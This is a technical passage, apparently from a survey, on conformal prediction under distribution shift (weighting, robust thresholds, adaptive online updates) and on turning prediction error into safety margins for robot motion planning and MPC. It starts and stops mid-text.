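Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, with five input variables. They resampled the test data to create a covariate shift in which some values of two inputs became more common. Over 5,000 random splits with a target of 90%, the shift lowered the average coverage of split conformal prediction from 90.2% to 82.2%. Using the true weights raised it to 90.8%. The weighted coverage varied more between splits than coverage had without the shift, entirely because the effective sample size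 was smaller.

In practice nobody knows the true weights, but the designer can estimate them by training a classifier to tell deployment inputs from calibration inputs. If the classifier gives an input a probability p of coming from deployment, that input's estimated weight is p/(1 − p). This requires inputs from deployment but not their outcomes. In the wing-section test, weights from logistic regression and from a random forest both gave an average coverage of 91.0%. Logistic regression had the correct form for this artificial shift. The random forest gave a probability of exactly 1, and therefore an infinite weight, in about 2% of cases. Even after Tibshirani and colleagues limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99, some of its prediction intervals were much longer than those from logistic regression.

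That problem grows with the number of input variables. A classifier can perfectly separate day from night using camera images, and the estimated weights are then zero or infinite, even if the predictor makes the same errors at both times. When the shift acts through a simpler variable, such as the time of day, Tibshirani and colleagues suggest computing the ratio for that variable alone. This requires that images from a given time of day have the same distribution as before. Weighting cannot help with inputs that could not have occurred in the calibration data. The weights are also invalid if the relation between inputs and outcomes changes, as when a road is icy and the car's sensors do not register it. Angelopoulos and colleagues note a version of the weighting for label shift, where the frequencies of the outcomes change instead.

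### Gradual drift

If conditions drift slowly, recent cases are usually a better guide than old ones, and the designer can use this without estimating a ratio. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, assign each calibration case a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 before looking at the data, and give the new case a weight of 1. They prove that

coverage ≥ 1 − δ − Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ),

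where dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole dataset changes when the new case and case i trade places. The measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the cases are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions of case i and the new case.

Suppose the cases are independent and the distribution changes by 0.0001 in total variation with each new case. With 1,000 equally weighted cases, the bound allows a loss of ten percentage points of coverage. If each case instead has 0.99 times the weight of the one after it, the bound allows a loss of about two points. A smaller factor would reduce the possible loss further but leave fewer cases to determine the tail. With a factor of 0.99, the new case has 1% of the total weight, so any tolerance δ below 1% gives an infinite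 threshold. A designer who needs a very small δ therefore has to keep old data and accept more error from drift.

The bound also holds when dᵢ compares only the scores, which can be a much smaller difference. Drift in features that the predictor ignores then does not weaken the bound, which is consistent with the small effect of moving from Boston to Singapore. Barber and colleagues found that the coverage of ordinary conformal prediction on Australian electricity-use data fell far below its 90% target for a long stretch, while the weighted version stayed close to the target. If the data are exchangeable, these fixed weights do not reduce coverage, whereas badly estimated likelihood ratios can. But the designer cannot compute the bound without knowing the distances dᵢ, and choosing the weights means assuming that the weighted distances are small.

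### Allowing for a bounded shift

A designer who cannot say how conditions will change may still be willing to limit how much they change. The threshold then has to work for every distribution within that limit. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, measure the change with an f-divergence, which compares the probability densities of two distributions P and Q:

D(Q, P) = average over P of f(density of Q / density of P),

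where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. The choice f(t) = (t − 1)² gives the chi-square divergence, for which the calculation is short. Suppose a fraction p of the calibration distribution's scores lie above the threshold. The worst distribution within divergence r makes all of those scores more likely by the same factor and the others less likely, until the fraction above the threshold reaches

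p + √(r · p(1 − p)).

The designer raises the threshold until the worst-case probability of exceeding it is at most δ. For a divergence of r = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the exceedance probability under the calibration distribution, p, has to be about 0.039, so the threshold is the 96.1% quantile instead of the 90% quantile. For δ = 0.01, p has to be about 0.0008, and a finite threshold requires at least about 1,200 calibration cases instead of 99. The same divergence therefore requires much more additional calibration data at the small tolerances that safety layers use.

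An f-divergence of this kind only reweights scores that the calibration distribution could already produce. If deployment produces errors outside that range, the chi-square divergence is infinite and no choice of r covers the change. The divergence can also poorly match a known disturbance. *Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (2024) considers inputs that an adversary may alter only slightly, and finds that translating this limit into an f-divergence usually gives a looser bound.

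*Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) sets two limits on the distribution shift instead of one. Up to a fraction ρ of cases may change in any way, and the score of every other case may change by at most η. Slightly noisier sensors would fall under η, and a few pedestrians who behave in an entirely new way would fall under ρ.

The threshold follows in a few lines. Pair each calibration score R with a deployment score R′, so that they differ by at most η except in a fraction ρ of pairs. Whenever R ≤ t, it follows that R′ ≤ t + η, except in those pairs. Therefore

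P(R′ ≤ t + η) ≥ P(R ≤ t) − ρ.

If t is the (1 − δ + ρ)-quantile of the calibration scores, the right-hand side is at least 1 − δ. The robust threshold is thus

q = (1 − δ + ρ)-quantile + η,

with a small increase in the quantile level, of about 2/n, for a finite calibration set. For the robot near a pedestrian, with δ = 0.05, ρ = 0.02 and η = 0.1 m, the designer takes the 97% quantile of the position errors and adds 10 cm. Aolaritei and colleagues prove that no smaller threshold works for every distribution within the two limits. The worst case moves all scores up by η and then moves a fraction ρ of them from just below the quantile to just above it.

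The formula also shows that the approach fails when ρ is as large as δ. The cases that may change arbitrarily can then use up the whole tolerance, and no finite threshold is safe. A designer with a tolerance of 1% therefore has to be confident that fewer than one case in a hundred will change in an unforeseen way.

Long and colleagues applied this threshold to the corrupted photographs and the turning vehicles, with δ = 0.1 and 1,000 calibration cases. They compared it with two stricter versions designed to reach 90% coverage in at least nine out of ten calibration sets. One uses a higher quantile level, and the other adds a fixed amount to the threshold, as in distributionally robust optimisation. The table gives the results for slightly blurred photographs and for turning vehicles.

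| Threshold | Photographs: coverage | Photographs: median labels per set | Photographs: trials with all labels | Vehicles: coverage | Vehicles: radius of set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 87.4% | 1.8 | 0% | 66.9% | 20.3 m |
| Robust, 90% on average | 90.7% | 2.5 | 0% | 90.5% | 30.2 m |
| Robust, higher quantile level | 96.0% | 6.8 | 0% | 96.9% | 36.7 m |
| Robust, fixed amount added | 96.7% | 10.7 | 34% | 94.1% | 33.1 m |

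In 34% of trials, adding a fixed amount to the threshold produced sets containing all 1,000 labels, which always cover the truth but are useless. This happened because the score is one minus the probability of the correct label, so it cannot exceed 1. The quantile was already close to 1, and the added amount pushed the threshold above 1. Distances have no such limit, so for vehicles the same method gave a smaller radius than the higher quantile level did. But even the smallest robust radius is 30 m, and a planner could hardly find a path around a region that large. Much of that radius comes from the crude prediction of constant speed and heading, which a robust threshold can compensate for only by making the set larger.

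The version with the higher quantile level met its stricter target at the two lowest severities of noise, blur and fog. At higher severities, the shift exceeded the fixed limits and every method lost coverage.

### How large a shift to allow for

These results depend on how the limits η and ρ are chosen. For the photographs, Long and colleagues set them so that the basic robust threshold would reach 90% coverage at the lowest severity, which requires knowing how the classifier performs on corrupted images. Its success at that severity is therefore little evidence that a designer could have chosen the limits in advance. Aolaritei and colleagues faced the same difficulty with photographs from wildlife cameras in new locations. The smallest sets that reached 90% coverage had about 7 of 182 possible labels, but finding the right limits meant testing many combinations on the new locations. They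 leave estimating the limits automatically to future work.

A designer who knows how strongly the score responds to the inputs can set η from the size of the input disturbance. If inputs move by at most u and the score changes by at most k per unit of input, η = ku is sufficient. Aolaritei and colleagues found that a k valid everywhere was too large to be useful, so they used a small fixed value, k = 2, which was enough in their tests. For the chi-square version, Cauchois and colleagues propose procedures for estimating the radius, one of which depends on which directions of change the designer considers possible. Aolaritei and colleagues considered these procedures complex to compute and their assumptions restrictive, so they tuned the radius separately for each disturbance. This was difficult because coverage was very sensitive to the radius.

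*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) states that the size of the shift cannot be known without prior knowledge, and aims to make the unknown part smaller. It assumes that the shift depends on something the robot can observe, such as traffic density. A generative model learns how prediction errors vary with this quantity, then produces synthetic calibration scores for the robot's current conditions. The robust threshold only has to absorb the difference between the synthetic and real scores. The designer estimates that difference from a few trajectories recorded under the same conditions or, if there are none, under the most similar conditions on record.

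In one simulation, a vehicle in a two-lane corridor had to avoid two moving obstacles whose paths shifted across ten environments. The generative model was trained on data from five of these environments and had not seen the other five. With the robust threshold, the vehicle reached the 90% target for both safety and coverage in all ten. Thresholds from one fixed calibration distribution led to frequent violations when the vehicle followed a single plan made at the start, and thresholds from synthetic scores without the robust allowance also led to some. Replanning at every step prevented many of the collisions even where coverage was poor, so safety falls less than coverage when the planner can react in time. With 500 to 1,000 synthetic scores, computation took less than half a second per step, compared with about 42 ms for planning alone. The simulated vehicle's time step was 125 ms, so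 a real vehicle might need a faster model.

### Correcting the threshold online

If the layer soon learns whether each prediction was right, it can adjust the threshold as it goes. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed tolerance δ with a working tolerance δₜ that changes at each step t. The threshold is the (1 − δₜ)-quantile of the recorded scores, and the update is

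δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − mₜ),

where mₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the working tolerance by 0.0045, which widens the next set. A hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

The guarantee needs no assumption about the data. When δₜ falls below 0, the set contains every outcome, a miss is impossible, and δₜ has to rise again. When δₜ exceeds 1, the set is empty, a miss is certain, and δₜ has to fall. The working tolerance therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the updates over T steps gives

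δ_{T+1} − δ₁ = γ(δT − number of misses),

and because the left-hand side is bounded, the miss rate has to approach δ:

|number of misses / T − δ| ≤ (max(δ₁, 1 − δ₁) + γ) / (γT).

The proof requires that the sets be allowed to contain every outcome. *When World Models Lie* (2026), which uses the method to analyse the safety of robots with learned world models, states the result only for an update that puts no limits on δₜ. If a designer caps the set's size so that the robot can keep moving, the guarantee no longer holds.

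Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with γ = 0.005 and a target of 90%. They measured coverage as a moving average over about two years of trading days. With a fixed tolerance, this average moved far from the target for some stocks, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive tolerance kept it close to the target for all 12. A two-year average cannot show whether the misses clustered within a few days.

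Conformal decision theory applies the same kind of update to the decision itself and needs no prediction set. Let λ again be a setting that makes the system more aggressive, such as a speed limit near people, and let Lₜ be the loss at step t, between 0 and B. To keep the average loss near a limit ε, the layer uses

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + γ(ε − Lₜ).

The robot slows down after large losses and speeds up after small ones. Suppose there is a cautious setting λ₀ at or below which the loss never exceeds ε. Then λ cannot fall further once it is below λ₀, and if it starts above λ₀, adding up the updates gives

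average loss ≤ ε + (λ₁ − λ₀ + γB) / (γT).

This avoids wide prediction sets for errors that do not affect the decision, but it requires a safe setting. Stopping may not be safe for a robot in the middle of a road.

### Clustered misses

A long-run average permits many misses close together. From any step s onwards, the sum of the updates limits the number of misses in the next T steps to

δT + (δₛ + γ)/γ.

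With δₛ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the second term is 21, and these extra misses can occur close together. In the worst case, the layer misses 23 times in a row before δₜ falls below 0. At ten checks a second, this takes 2.3 seconds, which is long enough for a collision. The worst case requires errors larger than almost all recorded ones, but an abrupt change in conditions can produce such errors.

Easy conditions weaken the limit. If the calibration scores come from heavy traffic and the robot drives through empty streets for an hour, nearly every prediction is a hit and δₜ rises. Suppose it reaches 0.6 before the robot turns into a crowded market. There could then be up to 134 misses in a row, lasting more than 13 seconds. Replacing old scores with recent ones reduces this build-up, but the sets are still smallest just before conditions become difficult.

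A layer can also have exactly the right average miss rate even though its sets contain no information. With δ = 0.1, for example, it could report the whole plane nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time. Rahaman and colleagues object to adaptive methods in motion planning for a similar reason, since an average over time does not ensure safety at each moment.

Feedback may also come too late or not at all. A predictor that forecasts six seconds ahead, ten times a second, issues 60 forecasts before the first can be checked. When the safety layer blocks a command, there is no way to observe what that command would have done. The layer's interventions can also change how people nearby behave.

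### Faster correction and fallbacks

A larger step size speeds up correction. With γ = 0.05, three misses in a row take δₜ from 0.1 to below 0. But the prediction set then contains every outcome for about the next eight checks, so the layer cannot approve any action and the robot stops for most of a second. Gibbs and Candès describe the choice of γ as a trade-off between adaptability and stability. In their analysis, the best γ grows with the square root of the change in the ideal working tolerance from one step to the next, but the designer does not know how large that change is.

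*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) runs several step sizes in parallel instead of fixing one, and gives more weight to those that have recently worked best. The method adapts when the speed of the shift changes, and its guarantees cover shorter stretches of time. These guarantees translate into coverage only if the distribution of the scores is reasonably smooth. They still concern averages over a stretch, and the method still learns from past outcomes.

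A monitor can instead decide when to stop relying on the estimate. Barber and colleagues mention tests that check exchangeability continuously and can detect a change point. Such a test can work like a series of fair bets. If the scores are exchangeable, a new score falls among the largest tenth of those seen so far about 10% of the time. The monitor starts with a stake of 1, multiplies it by 5.5 after each such score and halves it after any other, so the stake does not grow on average: 0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1. The probability that the stake ever reaches 1,000 is then at most one in a thousand, however long the robot runs. If the first five scores are all in the largest tenth, the stake passes 5,000 and the layer can switch to its backup policy. After a long quiet period, the stake is close to zero and an alarm takes much longer, so a practical monitor has to restart its bets regularly.

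This monitor also reacts only after errors occur. A monitor that compares only the inputs can react before the first miss, but it does not detect concept shift and may stop the robot for a change that leaves the errors unaffected. If a single miss can kill somebody, neither faster updates nor a monitor of past errors is sufficient, because the margin has to hold when conditions first change. The designer has to set that margin before deployment, using an assumed limit on the shift, and can use online correction for the slower drift that follows.

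## Constraint tightening: turning prediction error into a safety margin

Constraint tightening is simple for a single time step. If a prediction may be wrong by 0.2 m, the robot stays an extra 0.2 m away. Plans with many steps are harder because errors accumulate, the tolerance has to cover all the steps together, and a new prediction can rule out a plan that the robot has already started.

### From an error set to a margin

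Let x̂ be the predicted state and E the set of possible errors, so that the true state is x̂ + e for some e in E. The plan has to satisfy h(x̂ + e) ≥ 0 for every e in E. For a linear constraint a·x ≤ b, such as staying on one side of a wall, the worst error is the one that points most directly at the wall. The requirement becomes

a·x̂ ≤ b − max over e in E of a·e.

If E is a ball of radius r, the last term is r‖a‖. The tightened constraint is still linear, so the planner can handle it as quickly as the original.

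For a curved margin the worst error is harder to find, and engineers use a Lipschitz constant L instead, which limits how much h can change per metre of error. The true margin is then at least h(x̂) − L·r, so it is sufficient to require

h(x̂) ≥ L·r.

If h is the distance between robot and obstacle minus the distance at contact, L is 1 and the extra clearance is r. Other formulas for h can make the check more conservative. In the earlier example, h = d² − 0.6², the predicted distance d is 1.0 m and the error is at most 0.2 m, so the true value of h is at least 0.28. The slope of h is 2d, so L is 2.4 for distances up to 1.2 m, and the tightened check leaves 0.64 − 0.48 = 0.16. If a designer wants one constant for a whole room, where distances reach 10 m, L must be 20. The required margin is then 4, which exceeds the predicted 0.64, so the filter rejects a safe position.

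### Tubes for the worst case

The most cautious error set contains every error that can occur. In a moving system, disturbances add up from step to step, and tube MPC keeps the sum under control by separating the plan from the error. Vogel, Carron and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction-Based MPC for Stochastic Linear Systems*, set out this separation for a system

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + w(t),

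where u is the input, w the disturbance, and A and B are known matrices. The planner computes a nominal path z with input v as if there were no disturbance. A feedback controller with gain K then steers the system back towards that path, using u = v + K(x − z). The error e = x − z follows

e(t+1) = (A + BK) e(t) + w(t).

The plan does not appear in this equation, so the designer can compute the error sets E_t in advance. These sets form a tube around the nominal path. The planner keeps z inside the state constraints shrunk by E_t. It also keeps v inside the input limits shrunk by KE_t, because the feedback uses part of the available force.

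For example, suppose the state is a position on a line, with A = B = 1 and a disturbance of at most 0.1 m per step. Without feedback, the error bound grows to 2 m after 20 steps. Feedback with K = −0.5 halves the error before each new disturbance is added, so the bound goes from 0.1 to 0.15 to 0.175 m and never exceeds 0.2 m. But the planner has to reserve 0.1 m per step of input for corrections.

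Few engineers know a firm bound on w. Vogel and colleagues note that worst-case designs are too cautious when large disturbances are rare, and unsuitable when the disturbance has no upper limit. One alternative is to estimate the bound from data and accept that it may occasionally fail. Wei (2024), in *Data-Driven Safety-Critical Autonomy in Unknown, Unstructured, and Dynamic Environments*, used conformal prediction to bound the mismatch between a simplified vehicle model and recorded driving. Wei then computed a tube of maximum tracking error from that bound and tested the method with a ground vehicle on rubber and foam floors.

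### Margins as quantiles

A chance constraint only requires the error set to contain the error with probability 1 − δ, so the radius becomes a quantile. For a linear constraint and a Gaussian error with covariance matrix Σ, the requirement is

a·x̂ ≤ b − z √(aᵀΣa),

where z is here the (1 − δ)-quantile of the standard normal distribution. If a has length 1, the square root is the standard deviation of the error in the direction of the wall. With a standard deviation of 0.2 m, the margin is 0.33 m for a tolerance of 5%, 0.47 m for 1% and 0.62 m for 0.1%. It grows slowly because Gaussian tails are thin. The errors in predicting people who may suddenly turn probably have thicker tails, and the margin for a small δ would then have to be much larger.

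This formula covers only errors towards the wall. A disc that contains a two-dimensional error with the same uncertainty in each direction, also with 95% probability, has a radius of 0.49 m, compared with the formula's margin of 0.33 m. Tightening every constraint by the disc's radius therefore also includes margin for errors that move the robot away from the wall.

If the distribution's shape is unknown, the designer can replace the Gaussian quantile with the split conformal threshold q and require h(x̂) ≥ L·q.

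### A guarantee for the whole plan

With a tolerance of 5% at each of 20 steps and independent errors, the probability of at least one miss during the plan is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The simplest correction uses Boole's inequality, by which the probability of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their probabilities. To keep the probability of any miss over T steps to at most δ, each step gets a tolerance of δ/T, which is 0.25% for δ = 5% and T = 20. This raises the margin for Gaussian errors from 1.64 to 2.81 standard deviations, and the minimum number of calibration trajectories for conformal prediction from 19 to 399.

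The shares can differ between steps. If the robot passes close to a pedestrian at only one step, the planner can give that step 4% and divide the remaining 1% among the other 19. The margin at the critical step then falls to 1.75 standard deviations, while the others rise to about 3.3, where the robot has room for them. Control engineers call this risk allocation. It makes the planning problem harder because the best shares depend on the path. It also works poorly with conformal thresholds, since a share of about 0.05% requires almost 1,900 calibration trajectories.

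Another solution is to calibrate one score for the whole trajectory:

s = max over t of ‖error at step t‖ / σ_t,

where σ_t is the typical size of the error at step t. The designer takes the usual conformal quantile q of these scores, and the radius at step t is qσ_t. A new trajectory stays inside all of its regions with probability at least 1 − δ, without any division by T.

The two methods differ most when errors are correlated across steps. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 calibration pedestrians turn unexpectedly and have the 40 largest errors at every one of the 20 steps. With δ = 0.05, dividing by 20 sets each step's threshold at its second-largest error, so the regions must cover nearly all the turning pedestrians. The single score uses the 951st smallest trajectory score, which belongs to a pedestrian who walked straight on. Its regions can leave out the 4% who turn because each of them counts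 as one miss instead of 20. If errors at different steps were independent, dividing would add little unnecessary margin, since 20 steps at 0.25% each would give a total miss rate of 4.9%, close to the allowed 5%. But a pedestrian who has left the predicted path usually stays off it, so the errors of real trajectories are strongly correlated.

The σ_t must come from data outside the calibration set. *Recursively Feasible Shrinking-Horizon MPC in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction Guarantees* (Stamouli, Lindemann and Pappas, 2024) uses the largest training error for each prediction. Vogel and colleagues use the mean and covariance at each step, which gives ellipses that follow the shape of the errors. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (2023) optimises the weights on one part of the calibration data and computes the quantile on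 another. Vogel and colleagues avoid that optimisation because the problem grows quickly with the number of samples.

Stamouli and colleagues compared the single score with division by T on 1,000 simulated trajectories of three pedestrians, with 20 steps and δ = 0.1. The single score's regions contained 973 trajectories, and those from division contained 984. If the calibration and test data were exchangeable, the single score should have covered about 900, so 973 is surprisingly high. The test trajectories may have been easier to predict, or the count may have included only some of the regions. The experiment supports the claim that the single score gives smaller regions, but it does not reliably show how much smaller.

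### Conformal prediction inside MPC

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, built these regions into a predictive controller. A neural network predicts the pedestrians' positions, and the designer calibrates a radius C(t, τ) for the prediction made at time t about time τ, with a tolerance of δ/T. At each time t, the controller looks for a path that satisfies

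h(x_τ, ŷ_τ) ≥ L·C(t, τ) for τ = t + 1, …, t + H,

where x_τ is the robot's planned state, ŷ_τ the pedestrians' predicted positions and H the number of steps it looks ahead.

The safety proof uses only the radii for one step ahead. The robot's state at time t + 1 comes from the plan made at time t, which kept it clear of the region predicted for t + 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, all T of these regions contain the pedestrians, in which case the whole run is safe. The radii for later steps affect the path's efficiency and whether the controller will find another plan at the next step. The proof assumes that the controller always finds one and that the robot does not change how the pedestrians move.

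In a first simulation, a robot moved among three pedestrians for 20 steps of an eighth of a second, with δ = 0.05. Dividing δ by 20 put each threshold at the fifth-largest of 2,000 calibration errors. The regions predicted at the start contained the pedestrians at every step in 498 of 500 test trajectories, or 99.6%, above the required 95%. Replanning reduced the average value of the planning objective, which penalised high speeds, from 414 to 367, because predictions for a given moment improve as it approaches.

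The second test simulated a car at an intersection with four pedestrians for 60 planning steps, and the method departed from the theory in three ways. With 1,500 calibration trajectories, dividing 5% by 60 would have set each threshold to the largest recorded error, so Lindemann and colleagues divided by 30. Over 60 steps, Boole's inequality then guarantees only 90% coverage. For each number of steps ahead, they also used the smallest of the radii calibrated at different times. Finally, they added slack variables, which let the planner violate a tightened constraint for a penalty when it would otherwise have no plan.

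The car violated the safety constraint in one of 100 runs. This is encouraging for the practical controller, but it does not test the theorem, because the controller no longer meets the theorem's conditions. With one violation in 100 runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true violation rate is 4.7%.

### Regions that follow changing conditions

The radii of Lindemann and colleagues stay fixed during the drive. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* (Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) instead adjusts them with the update of Gibbs and Candès, using only errors observed on the current obstacle. Each number of steps ahead has its own working tolerance. The error of a prediction six steps ahead is known only six steps later, so the controller scores the prediction it made six steps ago and applies the resulting radius to the new one. This substitution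 is reasonable while conditions change slowly, but no proof supports it, and the guarantee covers only predictions one step ahead.

If the controller finds a plan at every step, the update's limit on the number of misses also gives a lower bound on the average probability of safety. With an initial working tolerance of 0.05 and a step size of 0.005, the limit allows 11 extra misses. A three-second encounter at 20 updates a second has only 60 updates, so those misses could add 18 percentage points to the miss rate, and the guarantee is weak for encounters this short. In practice, Dixit and colleagues keep the working tolerance between 0 and 1, which their proof does not account for.

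Dixit and colleagues tested the controller on a simulated drone that had to dodge a frisbee, with 1,000 runs for each tolerance. At δ = 0.05, the drone avoided the frisbee whenever the planner found a solution. On average, it passed 36% closer to the frisbee than with a Gaussian error estimate from a Kalman filter, and 45% closer than with a distributionally robust method based on resampled predictions. But the planner failed to find a solution in 19% of runs, compared with 2% and 10% for the other two methods. They attribute this to sudden changes in the size of the regions when the step size is too large. The avoidance rates exclude the runs without a solution, which are the ones in which the drone most needed a backup.

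The synthetic calibration data of Rahaman and colleagues can instead preserve a guarantee for the whole drive. In the full version of their method, a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic samples, generates whole trajectories given an observed quantity such as traffic density. This may be too slow for real-time use, so in their experiments they generated only prediction errors, given the obstacles' average sideways speed during a short initial period. The controller combines the errors into one score over all times and obstacles.

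The two obstacles kept to their lanes in the original calibration data, but in the ten test environments they drifted sideways by different amounts and moved slightly faster. With the robust allowance, safety was near-perfect even when the vehicle followed a plan fixed at the start. However, sideways speed is closely related to the error that the drift causes, and traffic density may predict errors less well. The method also assumes that conditions stay the same after the initial period.

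Rahaman and colleagues estimated the allowance from recorded trajectories and also computed it from a theoretical bound on the diffusion model's error. The second method leaves a gap in the guarantee, because the bound limits the root-mean-square difference between synthetic and real scores, while the allowance has to cover the largest difference, which can be much greater. Both versions performed well in the simulation.

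### Margins that block the way

Suppose a person walks towards a robot along the middle of a corridor 3 m wide, and both have a radius of 0.3 m. The robot's centre can be at most 1.2 m from the middle, and must stay at least 0.6 m plus the error radius from the person's predicted position. If the error radius grows by 5 cm with each step, no plan can get the robot past the person more than 12 steps ahead, even though there would be a 0.6 m gap between them if the person stayed in the middle. The error radius normally grows over the horizon. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026), which enlarges obstacles at each planned step for a robot that balances on a ball, explains that the error grows because an obstacle may turn or change speed within the horizon. Lindemann and colleagues found no feasible plan when they tried to plan their car's entire drive at the start.

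Replanning often solves the problem, since the regions shrink as the person approaches. It does not help when the uncertainty is about the robot's own position, because a robot that waits in front of a gap learns nothing new. van Dolderen (2025), in *Confidence-Adaptive Lipschitz-Managed Control Barrier Functions for Risk-Aware Control*, studied this case for a barrier function filter. With an estimated state x̂ and input u, the standard tightened condition is

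rate of change of h at x̂ ≥ −α(h(x̂)) + a + b‖u‖,

where a and b are proportional to the error radius and to Lipschitz constants of the terms in the condition. The standard design uses the largest error radius and the largest constants found anywhere in the workspace. Van Dolderen replaced both with local values. The error radius was smaller where position sensors covered the robot well, and the constants came from the part of the workspace that the robot could reach in its next two steps.

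The simulated robot had to pass through a series of gaps. With global values, the filter needed 0.97 m of free space beyond the robot's size. Using a local error radius reduced this to 0.45 m, and adding local constants reduced it to 0.34 m. In a second course full of obstacles, the figures were 1.08, 0.41 and 0.34 m. Only the version with both changes reached the goal. The narrowest gap left 0.34 m, so that version might have passed through a tighter one. The results are averages over three random seeds.

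Most of the gain came from the local error radius, which does not reduce safety as long as the reported radius is an upper bound. The local constants are more questionable because they come from sampled slopes, and the filter discards the steepest ones. When the robot stops making progress near an obstacle, the filter discards more slopes and lowers the speed limit. The worst-case proof then no longer holds, so the robot loses its guarantee where it has the least space, although any collision would be slower.

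The error radius was also slightly too small. Van Dolderen used three standard deviations and counted this as 99.7% confidence, but that figure is for one coordinate. For two independent coordinates, a disc of that radius contains 98.9% of errors. At 50 position estimates a second, about one estimate every two seconds has an error outside the disc. The robot still never collided in these runs, which shows that a safe result can depend a lot on slack elsewhere in the design.

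Local margins cannot make up for poor sensors. When van Dolderen raised the maximum noise from 0.10 to 0.15 m, the required free space rose to 0.51 m and the robot got stuck again.

### Plans that stop being feasible

A controller is recursively feasible if having a plan that satisfies the constraints now ensures that it will have one at the next step. Tightened constraints can break this property even when the robot follows its plan exactly. Suppose a robot plans to stop at position 5 on a line, and the first prediction places a pedestrian's final position between 6 and 8. Two steps later, the predicted range is 4.5 to 6.5. The robot's goal is now inside that range, and the robot may be too close to choose another stopping point.

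Stamouli and colleagues solve this problem by keeping the old regions. If both regions are correct, the pedestrian will end up where they overlap, between 6 and 6.5, and position 5 is still safe. The planned state x_τ therefore has to satisfy the tightened constraint for only one of the predictions made so far:

max over s ≤ t of { h(x_τ, ŷ_τ made at time s) − L·C(s, τ) } ≥ 0.

Each new prediction can only enlarge the set of permitted positions, so the rest of the previous plan is still valid. The argument requires a shrinking horizon, in which every plan ends at the same final time. Otherwise, each new plan would need an extra step at the end. The robot must also follow its model exactly and have a feasible plan at the start.

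The regions made at all times must hold simultaneously, so the single trajectory score is essential. A run of 20 steps involves 210 pairs of prediction time and predicted time. Dividing δ = 0.1 among them would require at least 2,099 calibration trajectories, and Stamouli and colleagues had 610. In one simulated run, their controller kept the robot's target available throughout, while the method of Lindemann and colleagues had no feasible plan at step 2. This run illustrates the mechanism but does not show how often it matters.

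Keeping old regions has a drawback when a pedestrian moves unexpectedly. Suppose the new region lies between 2 and 4 and does not overlap the old one. Every position is then outside at least one of the two regions, so the constraint permits every position, including the pedestrian's most likely one. The guarantee still holds on average, because the two regions cannot both be correct and the tolerance δ already includes such cases. But the controller can detect this situation, and a sensible design would discard the old region or switch to a backup policy.

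Vogel and colleagues obtain recursive feasibility under disturbances to the robot itself. Each new plan starts from the nominal state that the previous plan predicted rather than the measured state, so a gust of wind cannot make the nominal plan infeasible. The feedback controller and the cost use the measured state. The true state stays in the tube with probability 1 − δ over the whole run. As in ordinary MPC, the plan must also end in an invariant set. If the tube is wider than the available space, no initial plan is feasible.

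A backup policy can serve the same purpose. In *OcclusionCBF* (2026), a filter for robots that may meet people or vehicles hidden from view, the backup input satisfies every constraint as long as the robot is in a state from which the backup can recover, so the filter always has at least one permitted input. The proof assumes that when a new prediction changes the set of recoverable states, the robot is already inside the new set. *Safe, Out-of-Distribution-Adaptive MPC with Conformalized Neural Network Ensembles* (2024) likewise combines conformal regions with a fallback controller for situations unlike the training data.

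### Small and large misses

A prediction set does not show how likely the errors inside it are or how large the errors outside it can be, so constraint tightening cannot account for either. The planner may take a long detour to avoid a very small chance of brushing an obstacle, because it cannot weigh the detour against the risk.

Suppose that at two crossings, 95% of prediction errors are below 0.3 m. At the first crossing, the remaining errors reach 0.35 m. At the second, they reach 3 m because some people start to run. With δ = 0.05, the robot uses a radius of 0.3 m at both and approaches them at the same speed. Reducing δ to 0.01 would hardly change the first radius but could raise the second to almost 3 m, which might leave no way through. Slowing down at the second crossing would often be better, but the planner can choose to do so only if its objective or constraints depend on how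 bad it would be for an error to exceed the radius.

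## Risk-sensitive objectives and constraints

A chance constraint does not account for the severity of violations either. Suppose a robot has two plans for passing a person surrounded by a protected zone. Under both plans, the robot stays 0.4 m outside the zone with probability 97% and enters it with probability 3%. If it enters, it stops after 0.1 m on the slow plan but travels 1.5 m into the zone on the fast plan. Both plans satisfy a chance constraint with a tolerance of 5%. Ranking the slow plan above the fast one requires a risk measure, a rule that turns the whole distribution of losses into one number. Here the loss Z is the depth of the intrusion in metres, which is negative while the robot is outside the zone.

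### Four ways to measure risk

The value-at-risk (VaR) at level δ is the smallest number that the loss exceeds with probability at most δ. Requiring VaR to be at most zero is equivalent to the chance constraint. At δ = 5%, both plans have a VaR of −0.4, because an event with a probability of 3% lies beyond the quantile.

CVaR averages the loss over the worst fraction δ of outcomes. For the fast plan, the worst 5% is the 3% of intrusions plus 2% of harmless passes, so CVaR is (0.03 × 1.5 − 0.02 × 0.4)/0.05 = 0.74. For the slow plan, it is −0.1. The constraint CVaR ≤ 0 therefore accepts the slow plan and rejects the fast one.

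Planners usually compute CVaR with a formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000:

CVaR(Z) = min over z of { z + E[max(Z − z, 0)]/δ },

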